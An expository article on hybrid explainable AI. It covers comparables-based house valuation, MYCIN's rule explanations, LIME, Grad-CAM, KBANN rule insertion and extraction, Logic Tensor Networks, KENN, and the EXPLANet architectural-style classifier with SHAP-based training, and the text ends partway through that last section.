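# Hybrid explainable AI: combining neural networks with readable knowledge and past cases

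## What a hybrid model is and what it is compared with

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that aims to make the outputs of learned systems understandable to people. It focuses mostly on neural networks, which compute an output from an input through layers of arithmetic on numbers adjusted during training, often millions of them or more. People with access to these numbers can inspect them but can't read a reason for the output from them. A model with this property is called an opaque model, or a "black box" in older usage. One way to explain an opaque model's answer is to leave the model unchanged and compute an explanation afterwards. Another is to join the model to something people can read, such as logical rules, a graph of related concepts or a store of past cases. The joined system is a hybrid model, and the rules, graph or cases are its readable part.

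### One house, explained three ways

Suppose a model prices a small house and the owner asks why it chose that price. The house is 910 square feet, 106 years old, and a little over two miles from the centre of town.

One possible answer is a list of scores showing how many dollars each feature, such as floor area or build quality, contributed to the predicted price. Researchers call this kind of scoring feature attribution. In a photograph, the features are pixels or patches, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the image. The owner could instead get a rule, such as this invented one: houses under 1,000 square feet and within three miles of downtown sell for $550,000 to $650,000. A third possible answer is a comparable, the appraisers' term for a similar house that has already sold.

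In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) worked out the comparable version for sales in King County in the United States, and this house is one of their examples. One comparable sold for $600,000. The adjustment for its size, 1,180 square feet, subtracts $76,800. Its condition is one grade worse than the owner's house, which adds $2,800, and it is 0.05 miles farther from downtown, which adds $44,800. The adjusted price is about $570,700. Another comparable sold for $710,000, or $662,300 after adjustments. Averaging the two adjusted prices, with a little more weight on the more similar house, gives $620,200.

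The owner can dispute a table like this. Nearly $45,000 for 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) looks absurd, unless the column is not in miles, and the owner needs no training in statistics to notice that.

A bigger problem is that the model valued the house at $504,600, over $115,000 below the value the comparables give. The size of each adjustment comes from the model, but the adjustments are applied to real sale prices, and the model had undervalued both comparables, by 7.6 and 11.3 percent. The table is therefore a second estimate made with the model's help, and doesn't show how the model reached $504,600.

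### Rules and cases

Readable parts are older than the deep networks that researchers now attach them to. An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge as explicit if-then rules. Its rules and facts make up its knowledge base, which in later systems is often a graph. The best-known early expert system is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing severe infections and recommend antibiotics.

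Rule-based explanation starts with MYCIN, and *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how its explanations worked. When MYCIN asked a question, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was using. In this example, MYCIN had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). Under the rule, if the infection also came from outside the hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence" (.8 on the program's scale) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again showed the goal that this rule served. Typing HOW showed the rules behind an established fact or the doctor's own earlier answer.

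Every rule was built from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template. The program kept a tree of every goal it had pursued, including the rules it had tried and where they had failed. An explanation was a printout of part of that tree. This is called a built-in explanation because it consists of steps the system itself uses to reach its answer.

Case-based reasoning (CBR) solves a new problem by finding similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions, instead of applying general rules. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the standard description, a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise, retain. To estimate a house's price, the system retrieves the most similar past sales and reuses their prices, adjusted for the differences. If an appraiser or the eventual sale shows that the estimate was wrong, someone revises it, and the system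 then retains the house and its price as a new case. The simplest form of retrieval is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which finds the k stored examples closest to the new one and takes their most common label or their average value.

Comparables can also be the whole model. Angrick, Bals and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable Real Estate Valuation via Evolutionary Algorithms*, predicted the price of a Japanese property $p$ as a weighted average of the prices $v_i$ of earlier listings $p_i$:

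$$\hat v(p)=\frac{\sum_i s(p,p_i)\,v_i}{\sum_i s(p,p_i)}$$

Here $s$ is a similarity score calculated from the weighted differences between the two properties' attributes. An evolutionary algorithm chose the weight for each attribute by altering and recombining candidate settings over 200 generations, favouring those with the lowest error. The data covered about 723,000 listings, with those from before March 2017 used as the stored cases and the rest as the test. The predictions were off by 12.1 percent on average, compared with 14.3 percent for the best of three neural networks. Limiting the system to ten comparables per house, few enough for a person to check, barely reduced its accuracy.

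That result contradicts the common assumption that readable methods must be less accurate. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, note that complex models are not necessarily more accurate when the data are well structured and the features are good. House listings are a fair example of such data. But the case-based method's advantage depended on data cleaning, because the method averages the prices of neighbouring listings and one absurd price can distort the average. When Angrick and colleagues restored the only 565 listings that cleaning had removed, the case-based predictions became unusable, while the best network's error rose by 0.8 percentage points.

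### Explaining an opaque model after training

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that is applied to a trained model and plays no part in its predictions. Researchers usually compare hybrid models with explanations of this kind, but they disagree over whether anyone should rely on such explanations when the stakes are high.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the model and works like this:

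1. Divide the input into parts a person would recognise: the words of a text, or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed (for images, greyed out).
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, higher the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to these results, allowing it only a handful of parts, perhaps ten. The weights it assigns to those parts are the explanation.

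With $f$ for the opaque model, $g$ for the linear one and $\pi_x(z)$ for the closeness of copy $z$ to the original $x$, the last step looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z'$ is the list of parts still present in $z$. The idea is that a complicated function may look roughly straight close up, even if no straight line fits it overall.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, with snow behind every wolf and none behind any husky, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Of these students, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

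Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, does look inside, and in its original form it applies to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of that period. The layers of such a network produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the score $y$ for one class, say "dog", and calculates its gradient with respect to every cell of the maps $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that cell's value went up slightly. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map gives one weight for the map. The method then adds the maps together using these weights and sets anything negative to zero:

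$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The result $L$ is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 for the networks in the original experiments, which software stretches over the photograph as a heatmap.

Heatmaps of this kind can reveal faults in a network. They showed that a network Selvaraju and colleagues had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. In its training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. Adding pictures of female doctors and male nurses raised its accuracy on new images from 82 to 90 percent. However, a heatmap shows only which part of an image influenced the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a bright patch on a cat doesn't explain why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular.

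### Faithfulness and justification

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. The only complete account of an opaque model is the model itself, as both the LIME and Grad-CAM papers acknowledge, so a perfectly faithful explanation would be useless. Every shorter account leaves something out, and the practical problem is finding out how much.

Researchers measure an explanation's faithfulness to its model in ways that are not equivalent. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 images one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the result with the Grad-CAM heatmap. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that the two methods ranked the patches identically. This was better than the 0.168 to 0.220 that earlier methods scored, but it is still weak agreement. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on classifiers simple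 enough that the features they used were known in advance, and it recovered more than 90 percent of them. That is encouraging, but it is an easier case than an opaque model, whose features are not known in advance. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in dollars between the explanation's estimate and the model's. This tests only outputs, so an explanation could pass by reaching the same number as the model in a completely different way.

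MYCIN's printouts didn't have this problem, because they showed the rules that had run. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes another weakness, which Clancey found when he reused the rules in a program for teaching medical students. One rule read: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the knowledge base didn't include this reason, so MYCIN could state the rule but not justify it. It also couldn't explain the order of its questions, which often depended on the order in which somebody had typed in the rules.

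A person who asks for an explanation may want to know how the system reached its answer, or why the answer is a good one. The tetracycline printout accurately shows how the system reached its answer but doesn't explain why the answer is good. Conversely, two nearby sales at about the right price support a valuation however the model arrived at it, and that may well be enough for a bank deciding on a mortgage.

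In a user study, Zhang and colleagues asked 330 people to estimate the true price of a house or the true salary for a job, with one of four kinds of help. People who saw comparables with step-by-step adjustments gave the most accurate estimates, while a table of linear factors did no better than comparables alone. This is good evidence that adjusted comparables help people judge a price. Whether people understood the model is a separate question. The team also interviewed five property professionals, who liked the format because it resembled their own practice. However, one of them objected that the adjustments pass through imaginary in-between houses that had never had a market price.

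### What counts as a hybrid

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues gave hybrids a heading of their own in their survey, "Hybrid Transparent and Black-box Methods", and it covers a lot of ground:

- networks that take background knowledge from a knowledge base, as logical statements or constraints, which the survey credits with improving accuracy as well as explainability, and with making training more robust to wrongly labelled data;
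- neural-symbolic systems, which combine a network's learned representations with logical inference;
- Deep k-nearest neighbours, which compares an input with the training examples at each layer of a network and offers the neighbours as evidence for the prediction;
- "twins", in which a case-based reasoner borrows a network's feature weights to retrieve examples that explain its output;
- ensembles that stack transparent and opaque models together.

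These systems have only the two ingredients in common. A network trained under logical constraints may show its user only an answer. A twin shows examples but does not influence the prediction, so its explanation is post-hoc by the definition above, like LIME's. Readers can therefore infer very little about faithfulness from the word "hybrid", and it helps to ask three more specific questions about any such system.

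Hybrid models differ in whether the readable part decides the output, shapes the training, or only accompanies the answer. In house valuation, Angrick and colleagues' weighted average calculates the price from the comparables, while Zhang and colleagues' tables show comparables alongside a price the model has already set. Angrick and colleagues also fed the case-based estimate into the networks as one more input, and the best network's error fell from 14.3 to 12.7 percent. A user shown the comparables in that system would see information the network had received but could not tell how the network used it. Constraints that act only during training shape the network's weights, but the weights remain as unreadable as any others.

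**Who supplied the readable content?** Specialists wrote MYCIN's rules but left out the reasons for them. The house prices came from the market, errors included. An evolutionary search produced the similarity weights, which anyone can print out but no appraiser agreed to. Readable content can be wrong in all these cases, but its source affects who could notice an error and whether there is anyone to ask about it.

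**What remains opaque?** For houses, little has to remain opaque, because floor area and age are already named numbers and the similarity between two houses can be calculated from them with a formula. Photographs and free text have no such named features, so a network usually has to turn them into symbols before rules can apply, or measure their similarity before past cases can be retrieved. In Deep k-nearest neighbours, the retrieved training image is readable, but the distance used to select it is calculated from the network's internal numbers, so the selection remains opaque.

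## Logical rules built into a network or its training

An expert system like MYCIN is only as good as its rules, and a neural network trained from scratch starts without any of the knowledge specialists already have. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin tried to solve both problems by writing rules into a network's starting weights and letting ordinary training correct them. Other systems put the rules into the training objective, so that answers that break a rule count as errors. With both methods, people can read the original rules, but it is much less clear whether those rules still describe the network after training.

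### From rules to weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that starts from a set of if-then rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. The rules must be propositional, meaning they combine true-or-false statements and contain no variables, and they can't be circular.

Each unit in a network of this kind multiplies its incoming signals by weights, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold. It then passes the total $z$ through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives a number near 1 when $z$ is well above zero and near 0 when $z$ is well below. KBANN creates a unit for every conclusion in the rules. A condition that has to be true gets a link of weight $\omega$, a condition that has to be false gets $-\omega$, and the threshold is

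$$\theta = \left(P-\tfrac12\right)\omega$$

where $P$ is the number of conditions that have to be true. Towell and Shavlik found that $\omega = 4$ worked well.

The rule "A if B and C and not D" has two positive conditions, so the weights are 4, 4 and −4 and the threshold is 6. When B and C are true and D is false, the unit for A receives 8. Subtracting the threshold leaves 2, which gives an output of about 0.88. If D is also true, subtracting the threshold leaves −2 and the output is about 0.12. Every other combination of inputs gives 0.12 or less, so the unit behaves like the rule.

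For alternatives, such as "A if B, or if C", the threshold is only $\omega/2$, so one true condition is enough. When two rules for the same conclusion have several conditions each, KBANN gives each rule its own unit and joins these units with an "or". If all the conditions fed directly into one unit, a few from each rule could switch it on even though neither rule was satisfied.

At this stage the network can do only what the rules can do alone. KBANN then adds inputs that an expert considers relevant but the rules leave out. It also adds links of weight zero between neighbouring layers, which training can strengthen if they prove useful. KBANN trains the network with backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce the error on labelled examples. A network built from rules starts with confident answers, and training with the usual error measure hardly corrects these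 even when they are wrong, so Towell and Shavlik replaced that measure with cross-entropy, which does correct them.

### Recognising promoters in DNA

Their main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of bacterial DNA before a gene where the enzyme that reads the gene attaches. The data were 106 sequences of 57 letters each (A, C, G or T), and 53 of them contained a promoter. The rules came from the biological literature. They required one of four patterns, such as TTGACA, about 35 letters before the start of the gene, and one of four others about 10 letters before it. They also required one of four "conformation" patterns, meant to capture the twist of the DNA. None of the 106 sequences met all these conditions, so the rules classified every sequence as having no promoter, which was correct for half of them.

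The public record of the dataset, Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (1987), lists results for five methods. The experimenters tested each learning method on every sequence in turn, training it each time on the other 105.

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Neural network without rules | 8 |
| A biologist's hand-made filters | 12 |
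| k-nearest neighbours, with k = 3 | 13 |
| Decision tree (ID3) | 19 |

A difference of four sequences, four errors against eight, is weak evidence. However, Towell and Shavlik later repeated the comparison with eleven orderings of the data and ten random starts for each, training 11,660 networks in all, and KBANN's lead was statistically significant.

KBANN's advantage was largest with small training sets, where its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the network without rules. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of the error rate it reached with 80, and the network without rules needed more than 50.

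KBANN's lead disappeared as the data grew on another DNA problem, finding the splice junctions where cells cut superfluous stretches out of a gene's copy. With the largest training sets, KBANN was two points worse than the plain network. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the splice-junction rules were too sparse to help much, and that rules may keep a network from finding a very different, better solution when there is enough data to find one. In results on 1,000 examples from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)*, KBANN had a lower error rate than the plain network on one kind of junction (8.5 percent against 10.8) and a higher one on the other (7.6 against 5.7).

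Towell and Shavlik also damaged the promoter rules on purpose. Adding one irrelevant condition for every two real ones did little harm, since training could weaken the useless links. Reversing conditions did much more harm, and once they had reversed 30 percent of them, the plain network did better. They advise people writing rules for such a system to include whatever might be useful but leave out anything flatly false.

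### Getting rules back out

None of this makes the trained network readable. Towell and Shavlik list as one of KBANN's limitations that the concepts it learns are "incomprehensible to humans". The promoter network had about 3,000 links, and training changed the weights that had been set to 4 and −4.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, therefore added a procedure for turning the trained network back into rules. An obvious way to do this is to search each unit for every set of links strong enough to switch it on, and write each set as a rule. This produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoter network, which hardly anyone would read. But many of those rules were variations on one pattern, "if at least M of these N conditions are true", and the new procedure looks for that pattern directly:

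1. For each unit, group the incoming links whose weights are close together.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete any group that can't affect whether the unit switches on, or that no training example needs.
4. Keep the remaining weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write each unit as a rule under which the weights of the true conditions must add up to more than the threshold.
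6. Simplify the rule to "M of N" where possible.

A small example in Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) has a unit with seven links and a threshold of 10.9. Three links, from A, C and F, have weights near 6 (average 6.1), and the other four have weights near 1 (average 1.1). With these averages, one strong link and all four weak links total 10.5, just short of the threshold, while two strong links alone total 12.2. The weak links therefore never make a difference, and the unit becomes the rule "2 of {A, C, F}".

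On the promoter data, the extracted rules were about as accurate on new sequences as the network, and significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method in the comparison, including one that edited the original rules directly. The extracted set had fewer rules than the original, with about as many conditions in total. Some rules were more complicated than "2 of {A, C, F}". One rule for the region 35 letters before the gene adds 4 points for each letter that matches TTGAT and 1.5 for each that matches TCC, subtracts 1.5 for each match with another pattern, and is satisfied when the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but point out that biologists already use very similar scoring tables.

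The conformation rules disappeared because training had made them irrelevant. The method that edited rules directly had dropped them too, and Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that those parts of the sequence matter less than the biological hypothesis suggested. This is probably the best argument for the approach, because specialists put in what they believed and got back a corrected version, in roughly their own language, that they could check.

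The extracted rules are a poor account of the network's mistakes. On the training examples, they gave the same answer as the network 99 percent of the time for promoters and 93 percent for splice junctions, but when the network was wrong, those figures fell to 10 and 31 percent. The 10 percent is probably based on a handful of sequences, because the promoter networks made few mistakes in training. Still, rules that give the right answer where the network gave a wrong one don't explain why the network made the error, which is what somebody investigating it wants to know.

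The rules' names can also mislead. The method assumes that a unit that began as "minus-35" still stands for that region after training. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined. But if the original rules lack a term that the problem requires, training may change what an existing unit represents to fill the gap, and the extracted rule will keep the old name.

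These rules are a post-hoc explanation if the network still makes the predictions. They are then like LIME's linear model, except that they cover the whole network instead of a single prediction. If people replace the network with the rules, the rules become the model, so the explanation is built in and there is no longer a question of whether it is faithful. On both DNA problems, this replacement would not have measurably reduced accuracy, so there seems to be little reason to keep the network.

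### How much did the network contribute?

Ortega (1995), in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, tested how well the original promoter rules would do with no network and almost no learning. Ortega deleted the conformation requirement and allowed up to two mismatched letters in each remaining pattern. With these changes, the rules classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly, or 93.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for the rules as written.

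This figure overstates the rules' accuracy, because Ortega picked "two" by looking at all 106 sequences. Ortega also ran a proper test, in which a program chose the number of permitted misses from 85 examples and then classified 21 new ones with an average accuracy of 92.5 percent. KBANN, trained on 80 examples, had the same accuracy. The two tests split the data slightly differently, but the readable model matched the network with only one adjustable number, compared with the network's thousands.

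The network deserves some of the credit for that, because Ortega's changes had already appeared in the rules extracted from KBANN. Those rules ignored conformation and took the M-of-N form, and an expert had agreed that conformation could be dropped. The promoter experiments therefore support using a network to find out how a set of rules should change much more than they support keeping a network in use because rules were once built into it.

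Towell and Shavlik tried the same kind of correction on artificial problems, where they knew the right rules and could spoil them deliberately. On the easier of two problems, the M-of-N procedure recovered the original rules exactly in four of five spoiled versions. On the harder one, the network could not learn even its training examples when given seven of the fifteen spoiled versions, although they had hoped that a network with bad rules would fall back on learning from the data.

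### Rules as a training target

Unlike KBANN, Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) can use rules with variables, such as "every cat has a tail", which applies to any cat in any picture. In *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*, Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017) used LTNs on photographs in which boxes marked the objects and their parts. The system had to label each box, for example as a cat or a tail, and work out which boxes showed parts of the objects in other boxes.

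An LTN turns each box into a list of numbers. In this case, the list held the box's score for every class from an existing object detector, Fast R-CNN, followed by the coordinates of two corners. A predicate, which is a property such as Cat or a relation such as partOf, is a small neural network. The Cat network takes the numbers for one box, the partOf network takes the numbers for two, and each returns a value between 0 and 1. *Compensating Supervision Incompleteness with Prior Knowledge in Semantic Image Interpretation* (2019), a later paper on the same framework, describes these values as degrees of truth.

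Ordinary logic has no use for a statement that is 0.7 true, so LTNs borrow the connectives of fuzzy logic, which calculate the truth of a compound statement from the truth of its parts. With $a$ and $b$ for the truth values of two statements, one common version, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{not } a &= 1-a\\
a \text{ and } b &= \max(0,\,a+b-1)\\
a \text{ or } b &= \min(1,\,a+b)\\
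\text{if } a \text{ then } b &= \min(1,\,1-a+b)
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the rule is "if this is a cat, it has a tail", and the networks return 0.9 for the cat and 0.4 for the tail. The rule's truth value is then $1-0.9+0.4$, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the tail scored 0.9 or more.

"Every" needs a formula too. The original version of LTNs took the lowest value among all the examples, so a single tailless cat would make "every cat has a tail" completely false. Donadello and colleagues took a kind of average instead:

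$$\text{mean}_p(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\left(\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, so if nine cats fully satisfy the rule and one fully fails it, the rule is 0.9 true. "Every cat has a tail" now means, in effect, that cats normally have tails. The ordinary average also gives "every" and "some" the same truth value, so Donadello and colleagues had to handle "some" differently.

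Labelled examples go into the same knowledge base as the rules, as statements that should be true, such as "Box 12 is a cat". Training then adjusts the predicate networks to make the facts and rules together as true as possible. The loss measures how far they fall short of being fully true, so the rule that scored 0.5 above would add 0.5 to the loss.

Donadello and colleagues report that this labelled the boxes better than Fast R-CNN did. It also found parts better than a geometric rule of thumb, which calls one box a part of another if their types are compatible and enough of its area lies inside the other. The rule of thumb is a fairly weak baseline, since it learns nothing from the data. Donadello and colleagues also trained the system on versions of the data with more and more wrong labels, and the logical constraints made it more robust to the errors on both tasks. This makes sense because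 each label is only one statement among many, so when a wrong label contradicts the rules, the system can get a better total by rejecting it.

### Rules in a final layer

A rule can also act on the network's output. Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks (KENN) adds a layer after an ordinary network to adjust its predictions to fit the rules better. Daniele and Serafini (2020), in *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge*, give the example "dogs are animals", which is equivalent to "not a dog, or an animal". If the network returns 0.9 for dog and 0.4 for animal, the layer can raise the score for animal or lower the one for dog. It calculates a change for each rule separately, then adds the changes together.

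Each rule has a weight that determines its influence, and the system learns these weights from the training data along with its other parameters. If the data contradict a rule, its weight can fall to zero, and the rule then has no effect.

In an earlier study, Daniele and Serafini compared KENN with LTNs on the task of naming the relationship between two objects in a photograph. Both systems had the same hand-written rules. KENN outperformed both LTNs and the best previous results, and did particularly well on cases with no training examples. Since the rules were the same, how a system uses them evidently matters. One plausible reason for KENN's better results is that it can give less weight to a rule that doesn't fit the data, although comparing two whole systems can't isolate the cause.

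### Does knowing the rules explain the answer?

The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues credits such systems with better explainability. One definition in the survey requires an explanation to be both comprehensible to people and "an accurate proxy of the decision maker". The rule "Every cat has a tail" is comprehensible, but it is probably not an accurate proxy for an LTN.

A trained LTN labels a new box by feeding the box's numbers into the network for Cat, without applying any rules. That network receives only the numbers for that one box, so a tail in a neighbouring box can't affect its answer. The rule in the knowledge base connecting cats and tails only helped to shape the weights during training, so telling a user "this is a cat because it has a tail" would give a false account of the prediction.

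Training also doesn't guarantee that the network follows the rule. The loss combines all the rules and labels, so the network may fit some at the expense of others. It can also satisfy a rule in an unhelpful way. For instance, it can better satisfy "every cat has a tail" by recognising fewer cats. In the example with scores of 0.9 for the cat and 0.4 for the tail, lowering the cat's score by 0.1 raises the rule's truth value by 0.1, just as raising the tail's score by 0.1 does.

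Degrees of truth are also harder to interpret than they look. Suppose the cat scores 0.60 and the tail 0.45, which makes the rule 0.85 true. If the system reports everything above 0.5 as present, it reports a cat without a tail, which breaks the rule. Conversely, the Łukasiewicz "and" gives ten statements that are each 0.9 true a combined truth value of exactly 0, which doesn't match the ordinary meaning of "and".

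The rules relate the predicate "cat" to the predicates "tail" and "animal", but no rule relates any of them to the contents of a photograph. The detector's scores and the predicate networks do that, and both are opaque. The knowledge base therefore can't explain why the system thinks a particular box contains a cat. Promoters were an easier case because their rules defined them in terms of the letters of the DNA.

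### Checking rules and enforcing them

Defenders of such systems reasonably reply that obedience to the rules can be checked. An LTN can calculate the truth value of any rule on any set of boxes, including boxes that were not in its training data. The new pictures don't need labels, because the check only compares the system's answers with each other. It should count only the cases where a rule's condition applies, since "every cat has a tail" is trivially true in a picture where the system finds no cats. A bank or hospital could run the check every day to detect when a model begins to break its rules.

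Written rules are useful because they provide a list of things to check, which a plain network lacks. But, like the comparison in dollars for house prices, these checks test only outputs. A network may give "animal" a high score whenever it gives "dog" one, for reasons unrelated to the rule that every dog is an animal.

KENN comes closer to a built-in explanation, because its final layer takes part in every prediction. The layer adds up the changes from the separate rules, so a developer could print the scores before and after it and show how much each rule contributed. For example, the score for animal might rise from 0.4 to 0.7, mostly because of the rule "dogs are animals". The learned weights also show which rules the system has stopped using. This explains the adjustment but not the original score of 0.9 for dog.

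However, KENN doesn't guarantee that its final answers obey the rules. Its layer pushes answers towards them, and pushes from different rules can conflict. Being able to override a rule is useful when the rule is a rough generalisation about cats, but it is a serious defect when the rule is "don't prescribe tetracycline to a child under 8". If the past prescriptions in the training data were careless, a system that learns its own rule weights could learn to give that rule too little weight.

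A designer can guarantee that the system's output obeys rules of that kind. For "dogs are animals", the system can replace the animal score with the higher of the animal and dog scores, so scores of 0.9 for dog and 0.4 for animal become 0.9 and 0.9. The system then can't report a dog that isn't an animal, regardless of its weights or the picture. When many rules interact, a system can instead search for the highest-scoring combination of labels that breaks none of them. This works for any set of propositional rules that don't contradict one another, but the search can require a lot of computation, because 20 yes-or-no labels already have more than a million combinations.

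KBANN had an early form of this. Users could mark a rule as "definitional", which kept training from changing the weights and threshold of that rule's unit. Towell and Shavlik used such units in their splice-junction network. A frozen unit still computes its rule at prediction time, and its inputs are letters in the DNA sequence that anyone can look up, but training determines how the rest of the network uses its output.

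A guarantee covers only the relation between the labels. If the network mistakes a chair for a dog, the rule that dogs are animals makes it label the chair an animal too, and both labels are wrong even though they satisfy the rule. A network can even satisfy all its rules and get its final answers right while attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. This can also happen in probabilistic logic programs, which apply their rules to a network's outputs to produce the answer.

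## An expert knowledge graph in a classifier of architectural styles

The image classifier EXPLANet finds the arches, columns and pediments on the front of a building and predicts the architectural style from those parts alone. A Logic Tensor Network, by contrast, labels a cat without using parts such as its tail. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021) built EXPLANet as part of the X-NeSyL method, described in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*. The method also includes a graph of the elements that art historians consider typical of each style, and a training procedure that pushes the classifier to agree with that graph.

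### From arches to a style

The data are 1,092 photographs of historic facades, most of them taken with MonuMAI, a phone app from the University of Granada. Art experts labelled each photograph with one of four styles and marked 4,583 architectural elements of 14 kinds. The graph links every element to one or two styles:

| Style | Typical elements |
|---|---|
| Hispanic-Muslim | horseshoe arch, lobed arch, flat arch |
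| Gothic | pointed arch, ogee arch, trefoil arch |
| Renaissance | triangular pediment, segmental pediment, serliana (a three-part opening with an arch in the middle), rounded arch, lintelled doorway, porthole |
| Baroque | broken pediment, Solomonic (twisted) column, rounded arch, lintelled doorway, porthole |

EXPLANet works in two stages. An object detector, either Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet, draws boxes around the elements and gives each box a probability for every kind of element. The Faster R-CNN version keeps only the highest probability in each box and sets the others to zero. With $p'_m$ for the resulting list of 14 numbers for box $m$, the system adds up all $M$ boxes:

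$$v=\sum_{m=1}^{M}p'_m$$

This gives one number per element. A small network then turns the 14 numbers into a style, with no access to the photograph itself.

EXPLANet classified 86.8 percent of the test photographs correctly with Faster R-CNN and 90.4 percent with RetinaNet. ResNet-101, an ordinary image classifier, reached 84.9 percent. The test set had only about 220 photographs, so these leads amount to roughly 4 and 12 photographs. Naming the parts first does not seem to have reduced accuracy, but the test is too small to conclude much more.

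Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also tried replacing the second network with the graph. This version added up the scores of each style's typical elements and chose the style with the highest total. It was right only 54.8 percent of the time. One likely reason is that Renaissance and Baroque share three elements, which can't separate the two styles but make up 43 percent of all the elements marked in the photographs. The trained network must therefore get much of its accuracy from something the graph lacks, such as how much weight to give each element.

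### Crediting each element with SHAP

To find out how the second network uses the elements, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues turned to SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a feature-attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the elements and the winnings are the probability of a style. SHAP reveals the elements to the model one at a time, notes how much each one changes the probability, and averages the changes over every possible order:

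$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ elements, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when given only the values of the elements in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the elements in $S$ come before element $j$.

In an invented case with two elements, the model gives Gothic a probability of 0.25 with no information, 0.65 with only a pointed arch, 0.15 with only a rounded arch and 0.45 with both. The pointed arch adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.35. The rounded arch subtracts 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its value is −0.15. The two values add up to 0.20, which is the rise from 0.25 to 0.45.

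Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues used Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model, much as LIME does. They applied it only to the second stage, so the SHAP values show how much a trefoil arch contributed to the predicted style, but not why the detector identified one.

### Penalising conflicts with the graph

SHAP normally explains a model after training. In a procedure called SHAP-Backprop, it becomes part of the training. After each pass of the detector through the training photographs, the system trains a style classifier, calculates its SHAP values and compares them with the graph. An entry $G_{k,j}$ in the graph is 1 if element $j$ is typical of style $k$ and −1 if it isn't. For every element that the detector found, the conflict is

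$$\beta=\max(0,\,-G_{k,j}\,S_{k,j})$$

where $S_{k,j}$ is the element's SHAP value for the photograph's true style. The system then multiplies the detector's loss by $1+\beta$ (the linear version) or by $e^{\beta}$ (the exponential one). It can do this box by box, or apply the largest weight in a photograph to all its boxes.

In one published example, the detector reported rounded arches with a total score of 1.35 and a trefoil arch with a score of 0.2. The trefoil arch had a SHAP value of 0.04 for Renaissance, although the graph links it only to Gothic. The conflict is $-(-1)\times 0.04$, or 0.04. If the building really is Renaissance, the loss on the trefoil arch's box is multiplied by 1.04.

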